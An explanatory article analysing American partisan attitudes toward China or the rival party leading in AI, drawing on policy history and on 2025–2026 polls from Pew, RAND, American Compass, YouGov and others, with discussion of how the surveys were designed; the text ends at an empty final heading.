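# Partisan attitudes toward a rival country or the opposing party leading in AI

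## The AI race, the two American parties, and what "accepting" a rival's lead means

Partisan attitudes toward a rival's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) are the views that supporters of different political parties hold about a rival being ahead in the technology. The rival can be a foreign country, which in American surveys nearly always means China, or the opposing party at home. Governments justify much of their AI policy, from chip export bans to looser safety rules, by the need to stay ahead, though voters may not share that aim.

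Most of the evidence is American and dates from 2025 and 2026. Pollsters have asked people directly how they would feel about a Chinese lead in AI. But on the partisan side, they have mostly asked which American party would handle AI better, which doesn't show whether respondents would accept the other party being in charge.

### What "leading in AI" can refer to

The phrase "AI race" describes AI development as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one side can win. People don't agree on what counts as winning. For some, it means having the best models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) and above all being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly any mental work a person can. For others, it means having the most computing power, which depends on advanced chips and the data centers that house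 them. A country could also lead by having its AI used most widely, at home and abroad, or by gaining a military advantage from AI.

The American argument over selling chips to China depends on whether winning the AI race means reaching AGI first or having the most widely used technology. Every advanced chip sold to a Chinese company helps the rival under the first definition but extends American influence under the second. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, took the second view, saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes him and describes China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, as a program for spreading AI through existing industries, with no mention of AGI. So each country could lead by its own measure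 at the same time.

Survey questions rarely separate these meanings. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI "development and use", which combines two of them. A person who answers "10 out of 10" may be thinking of missiles or office software.

### Where the race description came from

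Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that likened the moment to the space race. Technology executives soon found the comparison useful. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

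Joe Biden's administration put much of this into practice. In October 2022 it imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. After ChatGPT came out a month later, some of his officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep its advantage permanently. Donald Trump also treated AI as a race, but he changed the policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

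Transformer tells this history to argue that companies promoted the idea of a race because it brought them contracts and lighter regulation, and that the idea misrepresents what China is doing. This argument is contested, and Transformer is an interested party. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed two of the research institutes that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy, as the article discloses. Still, the dates and statements hold up regardless of the motives. They show that administrations of both parties had been describing AI as a race for years before most of the polls were conducted, so it was not a Republican idea that Democrats then had to answer.

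### What the parties' leaders say

In July 2025, Trump introduced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* by calling it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, give a reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, which generally aim to reduce regulation, speed up building and spread American technology abroad.

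In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies tested that position. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day, during a trip to Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he conceded "we can put guardrails" on AI but named none, and that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins." Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he also rejected joint work with China, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). He was still rejecting global regulation when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global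 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Some Republicans disagree with the White House, and with one another, about state AI laws. Politico's *Poll*, a 2026 story about divisions among Trump's voters, reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the White House's effort to override these laws, and that the White House fought an AI safety bill introduced in Utah by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defeated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed by her fellow Republican Ted Cruz. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, wants the federal government to deal with national risks and leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children.

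The other quarrel is over chips, where the dissenters want a harder line than Trump's. In December 2026 four House Republicans went on television to criticize the administration's handling of Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Don Bacon of Nebraska wanted to know what Nvidia had sold and who had approved it, according to *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Neither group proposes letting China lead. DeSantis and Fiefia want room to regulate at home, and Bacon thinks the White House has been too easy on China.

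Democrats inherited Biden's policy of keeping the most advanced AI out of adversaries' hands, and their leaders have supported it fairly consistently. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries backed limits on chip sales to China in the annual defense bill (The Straits Times, *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia*, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen included stronger export controls in the AI plan he released as part of his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

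The party has no single position on almost anything else. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that in June Representative Lori Trahan wrote a draft AI law with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it the day it came out. Meanwhile, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, was proposing that the government take a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. He had also called for international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives attacked him for it.

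Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that their members plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and electricity costs. Trump can veto whatever they pass. His message to Republican voters is clear about speed but muddled about chips, while Democratic leaders are clearer about chips than about speed.

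### Four senses of "accepting" a rival's lead

A headline saying that some share of Americans "accept" a Chinese lead in AI could mean at least four things. Four hypothetical respondents show how much these meanings differ.

Walt, a retired machinist and a Republican, thinks China will be ahead in AI by 2030 because it builds power plants faster. He hates the thought, so he accepts a Chinese lead only in the sense of *expecting* it.

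Priya, a nurse and a Democrat, doubts that China will overtake the United States, but she *does not mind* a Chinese lead. If it happened, her concern would be about 2 out of 10, since she already uses whichever chatbot is cheapest.

Marcus, an independent, would like his country to be first in AI. But when a pollster asks him to choose between carefully tested AI with China ahead and untested AI with America ahead, he chooses the tested AI. He *prefers the rival's lead to a named alternative*, and his answer depends mostly on what that alternative is. If the pollster had offered him a slightly lower electricity bill in exchange for second place, he would have said no.

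Elena, a Republican, calls a Chinese lead a disaster, but she opposes the data center planned outside her town and would not pay more tax to subsidize chip factories. She is *unwilling to make sacrifices to prevent* the outcome she fears. Her case is probably not rare. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) noted that data centers had become unpopular enough by the 2026 midterms to trouble both parties.

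A person can accept a rival's lead in any combination of these senses, so an answer about one is weak evidence about another. RAND's question about how concerned people would be if China became the world leader would separate Priya from Walt, Marcus and Elena, who would all say they were worried. Yet those three would vote differently on almost any policy that required something of them.

The same four senses apply to the opposing party, but a party "leads" in AI by holding the government that writes the rules, buys the systems and decides how the army and the police may use them, rather than by building models. A Democrat may expect Republicans to run federal AI policy until Trump's term ends in January 2029 without liking it. Accepting the other party's lead is also a different commitment from accepting a foreign country's, because voters can remove only the party at the next election.

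### Party identity, dislike and cues

Party identity is a person's sense of belonging to a party. It doesn't require formal membership, and it often outlasts changes in what the party stands for. American pollsters usually ask people whether they consider themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents, then ask the independents which party they lean toward. Most lean toward one, and these *leaners* vote much as declared partisans do, so pollsters usually count them with that party. Some polls group people differently. Politico's compares people who voted for Trump in 2024 with those who voted for Kamala Harris, and splits the Trump voters by whether they identify with his MAGA movement. This leaves out people who didn't vote, and some Trump voters may not consider themselves Republicans.

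Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters and leaders, rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference. People can agree on AI policy and still distrust the other party. For example, a Republican and a Democrat who both want to stop chip sales to China may each believe the other's party would use AI to spy on opponents.

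A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, and supporters may adopt that position themselves. Few people have studied export controls, so taking a trusted politician's word is a reasonable shortcut. Cues can also turn people against a position. Some Democrats, for example, may become less supportive of "winning the AI race" because they associate the phrase with Trump. But a gap between the parties in a poll does not prove that cues caused it, because Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, religion and general views of China, and politicians take positions that they know their voters already like.

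### How the polls work

A *probability panel* is a group of people whom a survey organization has recruited at random, for instance by drawing postal addresses. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up, often for small payments. In both cases, the pollster then *weights* the answers, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. If people who volunteer for online surveys are also unusually keen on technology, an opt-in poll about AI will lean toward their views, however many people it surveys.

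The *margin of error* covers only the chance error from drawing a random sample. For a random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. Partisan comparisons use smaller groups, so their margins are larger. If the same poll includes 350 Republicans and 350 Democrats, the margin is about 5 points for each party and more than 7 for the gap between them. Weighting usually widens all of these margins. Many of the party differences that make headlines are smaller than the margin for the gap.

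What a poll measures also depends on the form of the question. In a *party trust question*, respondents choose which party would handle an issue better. This ranks the parties, but someone who distrusts both can still pick one. In a *trade-off question*, respondents choose between two goals. Politico's poll had them choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. This is closer to real policy than asking whether safety is good. But respondents have to accept that safety slows development, which some doubt, and "China develops faster" doesn't quite mean "China leads", because a country can develop faster and still be behind.

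Researchers can find out whether party loyalty causes an answer only with a *survey experiment*, in which randomly chosen groups see different texts or questions. For example, half the respondents might read a proposal for an AI treaty, while the other half read the same proposal with a line saying that Trump opposes it. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in support beyond the margin of error is the effect of that line.

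A *conjoint experiment* varies many features at once. Respondents might choose between two made-up treaties whose sponsor, cost, inspection rules and signatories all vary at random. If people pick 55 percent of the treaties with a Republican sponsor and 45 percent of those with a Democratic one, then having a Republican rather than a Democratic sponsor raises a treaty's chance of being chosen by 10 points, because the other features average out.

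Experiments may understate how much Trump's words have affected opinion on slowing AI down. By late 2026 many Americans had already heard what he thinks, so participants who read the treaty without his name may still have his view in mind.

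## Wanting one's own country to lead, and believing that it does

Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI, and they are less likely to think that China is already ahead. These are separate attitudes, since a person can want the United States to lead without expecting it to, or expect it to lead without caring much.

### How much Americans value a lead

The most precise party figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults from a probability panel. The survey asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", and 43 percent answered "extremely" or "very important". In the full results, published in Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), the most common answer was "somewhat important", at 34 percent,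 while 22 percent said "extremely", 21 percent "very", 13 percent "not too" and 9 percent "not at all".

Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent called a lead extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. About a third of each party chose the middle answer, so the parties differ mainly at the ends of the scale. Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to call it not too or not at all important (29 percent to 14 percent), though more Democrats rated its importance high than low.

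A gap of 20 points is much too large to be sampling error. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) lists 1,513 Republicans and leaners, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, and 1,826 Democrats and leaners, with a margin of 2.6. Both margins already allow for weighting. Because the two groups contain different people, the margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares:

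√(2.8² + 2.6²) = √14.6 ≈ 3.8 points

So the true gap is probably between about 16 and 24 points, give or take a point for rounding. That range accounts only for random sampling error. The cumulative response rate was 3 percent, counting everyone who ignored an invitation or dropped out of the panel, and weighting may not fully correct for the missing people.

Age divides Americans more than party does. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent considered a lead extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Men valued it more than women (50 percent to 36), and college graduates more than people without a degree (50 percent to 39). Republicans are older on average, which could account for part of the party gap but not most of it. The largest difference between age groups is 30 points, so for age alone to produce a 20-point party gap, at least two-thirds of one party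 would have to change age group to match the other, and the parties differ in age by far less than that.

RAND had found a much higher share in spring 2025. It asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6, and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest that the country must win, but the ratings don't support so strong a conclusion. Respondents can call something important without giving anything up, and the same person might also give a 10 to clean water and lower taxes. RAND published no party breakdown. Men and older people gave higher ratings, as they did in Pew's survey, and so did people who were more familiar with AI.

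In May 2026, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked registered voters how important "winning the AI race" was. YouGov interviewed 1,039 of them and kept the 1,000 who best matched the electorate by gender, age, race and education. Respondents could answer very important, somewhat important, not important or not sure, or choose "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress."

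| | Very important | Somewhat important | Not important | AI is not a race | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 32% | 18% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Republicans | 49% | 15% | about 4% | 19% | 13% |
| Independents | 27% | 21% | 12% | 23% | 17% |
| Democrats | 21% | 18% | 14% | 35% | 12% |

The "about 4%" is what remains after the other Republican answers, since the published chart has no label for it.

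American Compass's summary puts the share who called winning very or somewhat important at 54 percent, but the correct figure is almost certainly 50. The responses in its chart add up to 50, and the main text describes an even split. Weighting each generation's share by its number of respondents gives 50.5 percent. The party figures also make 54 unlikely. If a third of the voters were independents, Republicans would have to outnumber Democrats by more than two to one for the total to reach 54, which is unlikely because YouGov weighted the sample to match the 2024 presidential vote.

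The "even split" also depends on grouping the 15 percent who weren't sure with the 35 percent who said that winning was unimportant or that there was no race. The "not a race" answer combines two ideas, that AI is not a contest and that everyone gains from it, so someone who thinks AI will harm everyone, whoever builds it first, would have had trouble finding an answer that fit.

In the most recent of these polls, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked about competition with China as one of several government priorities. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under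 human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competition that important, though the article doesn't give the size of the difference.

Yet similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to promote innovation (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Indifference toward technology is therefore unlikely to explain Democrats' weaker interest in competing. The parties differ over whether the point of innovation is to beat another country. They may also have different expectations of AI's global effects. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

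AP-NORC conducted its interviews within two weeks of Trump's public refusal to slow AI down, which may have widened the party difference. Pew and American Compass had already found a difference, so his refusal can't have created it.

### Why the headline shares differ

| Poll | Date and sample | What people rated | Answers counted | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | U.S. world leadership in AI development and use | 6 or more out of 10 | 72% | no figure | no figure |
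| American Compass | May 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Winning the AI race | Very or somewhat important | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | The U.S. being the world's leader in developing AI | Extremely or very important | 43% | 54% | 34% |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Competing with other countries, as a government priority | Extremely or very important | just under half | higher | lower |

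Support for an American lead may have changed little between RAND's 2025 survey and Pew's 2026 survey, although the reported totals fell from 72 percent to 43 percent. Most of that drop disappears when the two polls use similar cutoffs. Counting only ratings of 9 and 10 would have lowered RAND's total to about 45 percent, while including "somewhat important" would have raised Pew's to 77 percent. (RAND's table numbers the ratings from 1 to 11 rather than 0 to 10, so a rating of 9 appears there as 10.)

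American Compass's lower share has more to do with the answer options. Four in ten voters said that AI is not a race or that they weren't sure, and Pew's online respondents had neither option on its question about importance. The other 60 percent rated the importance of winning, and 50 percent of all voters called it at least somewhat important. That is 83 percent of those who gave a rating, close to Pew's 77 percent. Nobody knows how the rest would have answered without those options, but the comparison suggests that a sizable group goes along with "leadership" as a goal unless offered a way to decline.

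The answer options also affect the size of the party gap. In American Compass's survey, Republicans were 25 points more likely than Democrats to call winning the AI race at least somewhat important. Democrats object partly to the word "race", and the gap falls to about 20 points among respondents who rated the importance of winning at all.

Sampling registered voters does not explain the low figure, because they tend to be older than adults in general and older people value a lead more. Other things being equal, a voter sample should have produced a higher share than Pew's. The effect of the date is harder to judge. RAND's respondents answered soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared and before the White House published its AI plan, while the other three polls came a year or more later. A pollster would have to repeat one of these questions word for word to measure a trend.

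### Who Americans think is ahead

In its questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was more advanced in developing AI just before it asked about importance. Respondents could also say that the two countries were about equal or that they weren't sure.

| | China is more advanced | The U.S. is more advanced | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
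| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% |

Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to say that China was ahead in AI than that the United States was, Democrats by a much wider margin. Nearly the same share of each party wasn't sure. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to think China was ahead (36 percent), but users were less often unsure and more often put the United States first (16 percent to 9). Men were also more likely than women to put the United States first (18 percent to 7).

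China's large advantage depends on asking people to compare the two countries directly. A month earlier, in *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), YouGov asked 1,068 adult citizens from an opt-in panel to rate each country's AI research separately, against the average country. Forty-eight percent rated American research better than average or the best in the world, and the same share rated Chinese research that highly. Twelve percent called American research the best in the world, and 6 percent said this of Chinese research. Many Americans therefore seem to think that both countries are good at AI, without a firm idea of which is better.

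The parties differed more in how they rated AI research. Among Republicans, 58 percent rated American research above average and 44 percent said the same of Chinese research. Among Democrats, the figures were 49 and 57 percent. YouGov surveyed only about 290 Republicans and 355 Democrats, so the party difference on American research could be chance, and the difference on Chinese research is barely large enough to take seriously.

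These answers may reflect more than views about AI. When YouGov asked in the same poll which country was better positioned for the future, Democrats chose China over the United States by 48 percent to 19, and Republicans chose the United States by 57 percent to 13. Some of those Democrats were probably thinking about Trump's presidency as much as about China. Democrats who told Pew that China is ahead in AI may likewise have meant, in part, that the United States is going the wrong way. But general pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because more Republicans in Pew's survey also said China was ahead than said the United States was, even with their own party in the White House.

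### Who is ahead

On the quality of the best models, the United States leads. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of its index on October 27, combining tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI took all of the top five places. The best model in the open-weights category, meaning models that anyone can download and run, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 46. (Moonshot hadn't yet released it for download.)

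The size of that lead depends heavily on the test. In the previous version of the index, the best open-weights model was only 3 points behind the leader, rather than 12. The gap widened because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, moving 60 percent of the index to ones with private questions or hidden answers, which companies cannot train their models on in advance. It also gave more weight to long practical tasks, as 杨 (2026) explained in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Chinese models evidently did better on the old mix of tests than on the new one.

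Chinese AI companies looked unusually close to their US rivals when Pew's respondents answered. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, the smallest on record, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* cited a Mozilla report for its estimate.

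An even smaller number had circulated in April, when Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American model led the top Chinese one by just 2.7 percent in March 2026. The lead was 39 points on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The percentage means little, because Arena scores have no natural zero. The scores predict how often people will prefer one model to the other. On the usual formula, a lead of *d* points gives the stronger model an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 39-point lead works out at about 56 percent, a difference ordinary users would barely have noticed, while the lead of more than 300 points that OpenAI's GPT-4 had in May 2023 works out at about 85 percent.

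The two countries are much further apart in private AI investment, which came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the same Stanford index as summarized by The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* notes that American companies also have plentiful Nvidia chips and use them heavily, while Chinese companies rely on leaner methods.

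China leads on other measures. According to The Next Web's summary, it has 69.7 percent of the world's AI patent filings, the largest share of publications, nine times as many industrial robot installations as the United States, and stronger energy infrastructure. Someone who judges AI leadership by industrial robots could reasonably answer "China."

But Pew asked about *developing* AI, which most naturally refers to models. If so, the most accurate answer was that the United States was more advanced, which was also the least popular definite answer, and "about equally advanced" was defensible in June. Republicans' answers were a little closer to the evidence than Democrats'. This is weak evidence that Republicans were better informed, because only 17 percent of them chose the United States and national pride would produce the same answer.

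### Does believing that China is ahead mean accepting it?

In Pew's figures, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead in AI, and they care less about an American lead. The same is true of women compared with men. These group averages can't show that the people who think their country has fallen behind have accepted it. Among Democrats, for example, those who think China is ahead might care most about catching up, while those who don't care might have no idea who is ahead.

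Pew asked the same people both questions, but its report doesn't include a table showing how many of those who thought China was ahead also considered an American lead important. The totals do allow a minimum estimate. Some 77 percent of adults called an American lead at least somewhat important, 23 percent didn't, and 36 percent thought China was ahead. Even if all of the 23 percent were among those who thought China was ahead, another 13 percent of adults would hold both views. So at least 13 percent of adults, or more than a third of those who thought China was ahead, considered an American lead at least somewhat important.

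By the same arithmetic, at least 16 percent of all Republicans hold both views, which is more than half of the Republicans who think China is ahead. They resemble Walt, except that he expects China to take the lead and they think it already has. Among Democrats, the minimum is 12 percent, or 28 percent of those who think China is ahead. The real shares are probably much higher. If the two answers were unrelated, about 28 percent of all adults would hold both views, compared with the minimum of 13 percent.

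The order of the questions may have affected the result. Everyone had to think about China's progress immediately before rating the importance of an American lead, which could have made some people more competitive and others more resigned. Pew didn't vary the order, so the effect is unknown.

In its poll, YouGov also asked whether American companies should share research with Chinese ones. Democrats rated Chinese AI research highly, yet they opposed sharing AI research by 49 percent to 15, with 37 percent unsure. They favored sharing *medical* research by 55 percent to 24, so they had no general objection to working with Chinese companies. Republicans opposed sharing both kinds, AI research by 64 percent to 12 and medical research by 43 percent to 27. In American Compass's survey, half of Democrats wanted to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China.

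This evidence doesn't prove that those Democrats would be upset by a Chinese lead. Priya could oppose sharing AI research only because she thinks no company should give its work to a competitor. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that Democrats have accepted second place.

Young adults come closer to accepting a rival country's lead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of people under 30 said an American lead was not too or not at all important, a larger share than among Democrats, while 26 percent called it extremely or very important. When YouGov asked about sharing AI research with Chinese companies, 34 percent of that age group opposed it, 23 percent supported it, and 43 percent weren't sure.

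## Fearing a Chinese lead

A person can object to China leading in AI without needing the United States to lead. A retired teacher, for example, might accept a British or Japanese lead and willingly use Japanese AI. But if Chinese companies built the best AI, she would worry about spying and about what the Chinese army might do with it. She might rate the importance of American leadership at 5 out of 10 and her concern about a Chinese lead at 9.

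A pollster could find out how common Ruth's view is by asking half of a sample about a Chinese lead and the other half about a Japanese one. No pollster seems to have done this, though several have named other countries in related questions.

### Polls that name other countries

In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 U.S. adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Forty-four percent trusted the United States, 43 percent the EU and only 13 percent China (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the results by party. Among Democrats, 54 percent trusted the EU and 36 percent the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted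 China (81 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of Democrats).

Democrats who distrust China on AI are not simply wary of foreigners, since many would rather have the EU write the rules than the US government. Two months into Trump's second term, that preference probably reflected their views of Trump as much as their views of the EU. The EU could also regulate AI well without leading in the technology.

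Public First, a London consultancy, came closer to asking about leadership when it asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose AI models they trusted. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people put their own country's models first, then Japan's, with American models just behind. Subtracting distrust from trust gives Japan +22, the United States +16 and China −8, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. These scores combine all 15 countries, so they don't show how Americans would feel about Japanese AI.

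Americans do see the two countries very differently. In March 2026 NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos asked 1,025 adults to classify ten countries. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, reports that 58 percent called China a rival or an adversary and 2 percent called it an ally. Japan was among the countries that people most often called allies. (Britain wasn't on the list.)

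Most Americans don't insist on being first in the world generally, either. In a 2023 survey reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 66 percent wanted the United States to share world leadership and 22 percent wanted it to dominate. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to want dominance, but only 36 percent of Republicans did. This evidence makes Ruth's view plausible and probably common, but it doesn't measure how many people hold it.

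### Concern about China's AI

In its spring 2025 survey, RAND also asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. Seventy-two percent rated their concern at least 6 out of 10, and 38 percent rated it 10. Almost exactly the same shares had given those ratings to the importance of American leadership.

A later poll with different wording produced a similar result. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) asked about half of its 1,254 adult respondents how concerned they were about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. Forty-five percent were extremely concerned and another 30 percent were somewhat concerned. The total of 75 percent was 3 points lower than in June 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

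To find out where the concern comes from, RAND compared people who were more and less familiar with AI, holding sex, education and age constant. Those who were more familiar rated American leadership as more important, but they were neither more nor less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND inferred that the worry comes from how people see China generally, rather than from fears about AI. If it came from fears about AI, the people most familiar with AI should have worried most.

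That reasoning has several gaps. RAND's chart shows concern rising slightly with familiarity, and RAND reports no test of whether the two slopes differ by more than chance. Someone familiar with AI, such as a daily ChatGPT user, may also think AI matters more but find it less frightening, which would leave their concern about China unchanged. Most importantly, RAND didn't ask about any other country's lead, or about a Chinese lead in any other technology.

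The Reagan Institute's poll partly fills the last gap and supports RAND. It listed 11 possible worries about China, and 71 to 82 percent of respondents were concerned about each. AI was in the middle at 75 percent, level with China's military build-up and slightly below Chinese purchases of American land. Many respondents seem to have been reacting mainly to the word "China".

American Compass found more variation when it asked people how much Chinese progress in AI worried them in each of six areas. Its "net concern" score is the share who chose the upper half of a four-point scale minus the share who chose the lower half, so a score of 36 means that about 68 percent were concerned.

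| Net concern | Hacking | Surveillance | Superintelligence | Military | Manufacturing | Biological research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomers (born 1946–64) | 83 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 54 | 51 |
| Gen X (1965–80) | 74 | 63 | 60 | 59 | 44 | 38 |
| Millennials (1981–96) | 52 | 57 | 40 | 32 | 13 | 15 |
| Gen Z (1997–2006) | 18 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 8 | −4 |

Every generation worried much more about Chinese surveillance than about Chinese factories. If only the country mattered, the scores in each row would be about the same, so RAND's conclusion is too simple. However, Americans already associate hacking and surveillance with China.

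People seem to fear a powerful technology in the hands of the Chinese government in particular. American Compass asked voters who opposed at least some chip sales to China which argument persuaded them most. The most popular answer was that AI is dangerous, especially under an authoritarian regime. Fewer than one in five chose the argument that the two countries are in a race and the United States needs the biggest possible lead. In the same survey, 76 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats thought the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. People who believe this have a reason to object to buying AI from a Chinese company that doesn't apply to buying a car from a Japanese one.

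### How the parties see China

Republicans see China as more threatening than Democrats do. In a July 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of 2,148 adults from a probability panel, 66 percent of Republicans called China's development as a world power a "critical threat", compared with 44 percent of both Democrats and independents (*Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025).

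The parties held similar views of China until the mid to late 2010s, according to The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens*. In 2018, 42 percent of Republicans saw China as a critical threat. By March 2022, 75 percent did, compared with 46 percent of Democrats, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Partisan Divides on China Continue to Grow*. A rise of 33 points in four years is too fast to come mainly from changes in who Republicans are, so many people must have changed their minds during a period that included Trump's trade war and the pandemic.

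American Compass asked voters in May 2026 whether China was an ally, a potential partner, a rival or an adversary.

| | Rival or adversary | Ally or potential partner | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Republicans | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Independents | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Democrats | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Boomers | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Gen X | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Millennials | 55% | 23% | 22% |
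| Gen Z | 48% | 26% | 26% |

(The published chart has no labels for most of the small "ally" shares, so the middle column includes what remains after the other answers.)

Democrats were about twice as likely to choose hostile descriptions of China as friendly ones. They are more open than Republicans to working with China, but few think of it as a friend.

The party gap is smaller on questions about technology. In the Chicago Council's survey, 68 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats said that keeping America's technological edge was a very important goal in relations with China. That 11-point gap is half the size of the gap on "critical threat". Since 44 percent of Democrats considered China a critical threat, at least 13 percent must have considered the edge very important without seeing China that way. The gap in distrust of China as an AI regulator is smaller still, at 8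 points.

Both gaps are also smaller than the 20-point gap Pew Research Center found when it asked about the importance of leading in AI without mentioning China. Perhaps some Democrats who don't care about being first still want to stay ahead of China. But Pew asked its question a year later and in different words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence suggests that most people in both parties would dislike a Chinese lead in AI, and that the share is higher among Republicans, but the size of the gap is unknown. RAND gave no party breakdown for its question about a Chinese lead. In its report on the 2026 survey, the Reagan Institute (2026) describes concern about China as bipartisan and gives party figures for fentanyl (85 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans), but none for AI.

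### If China became the stronger power

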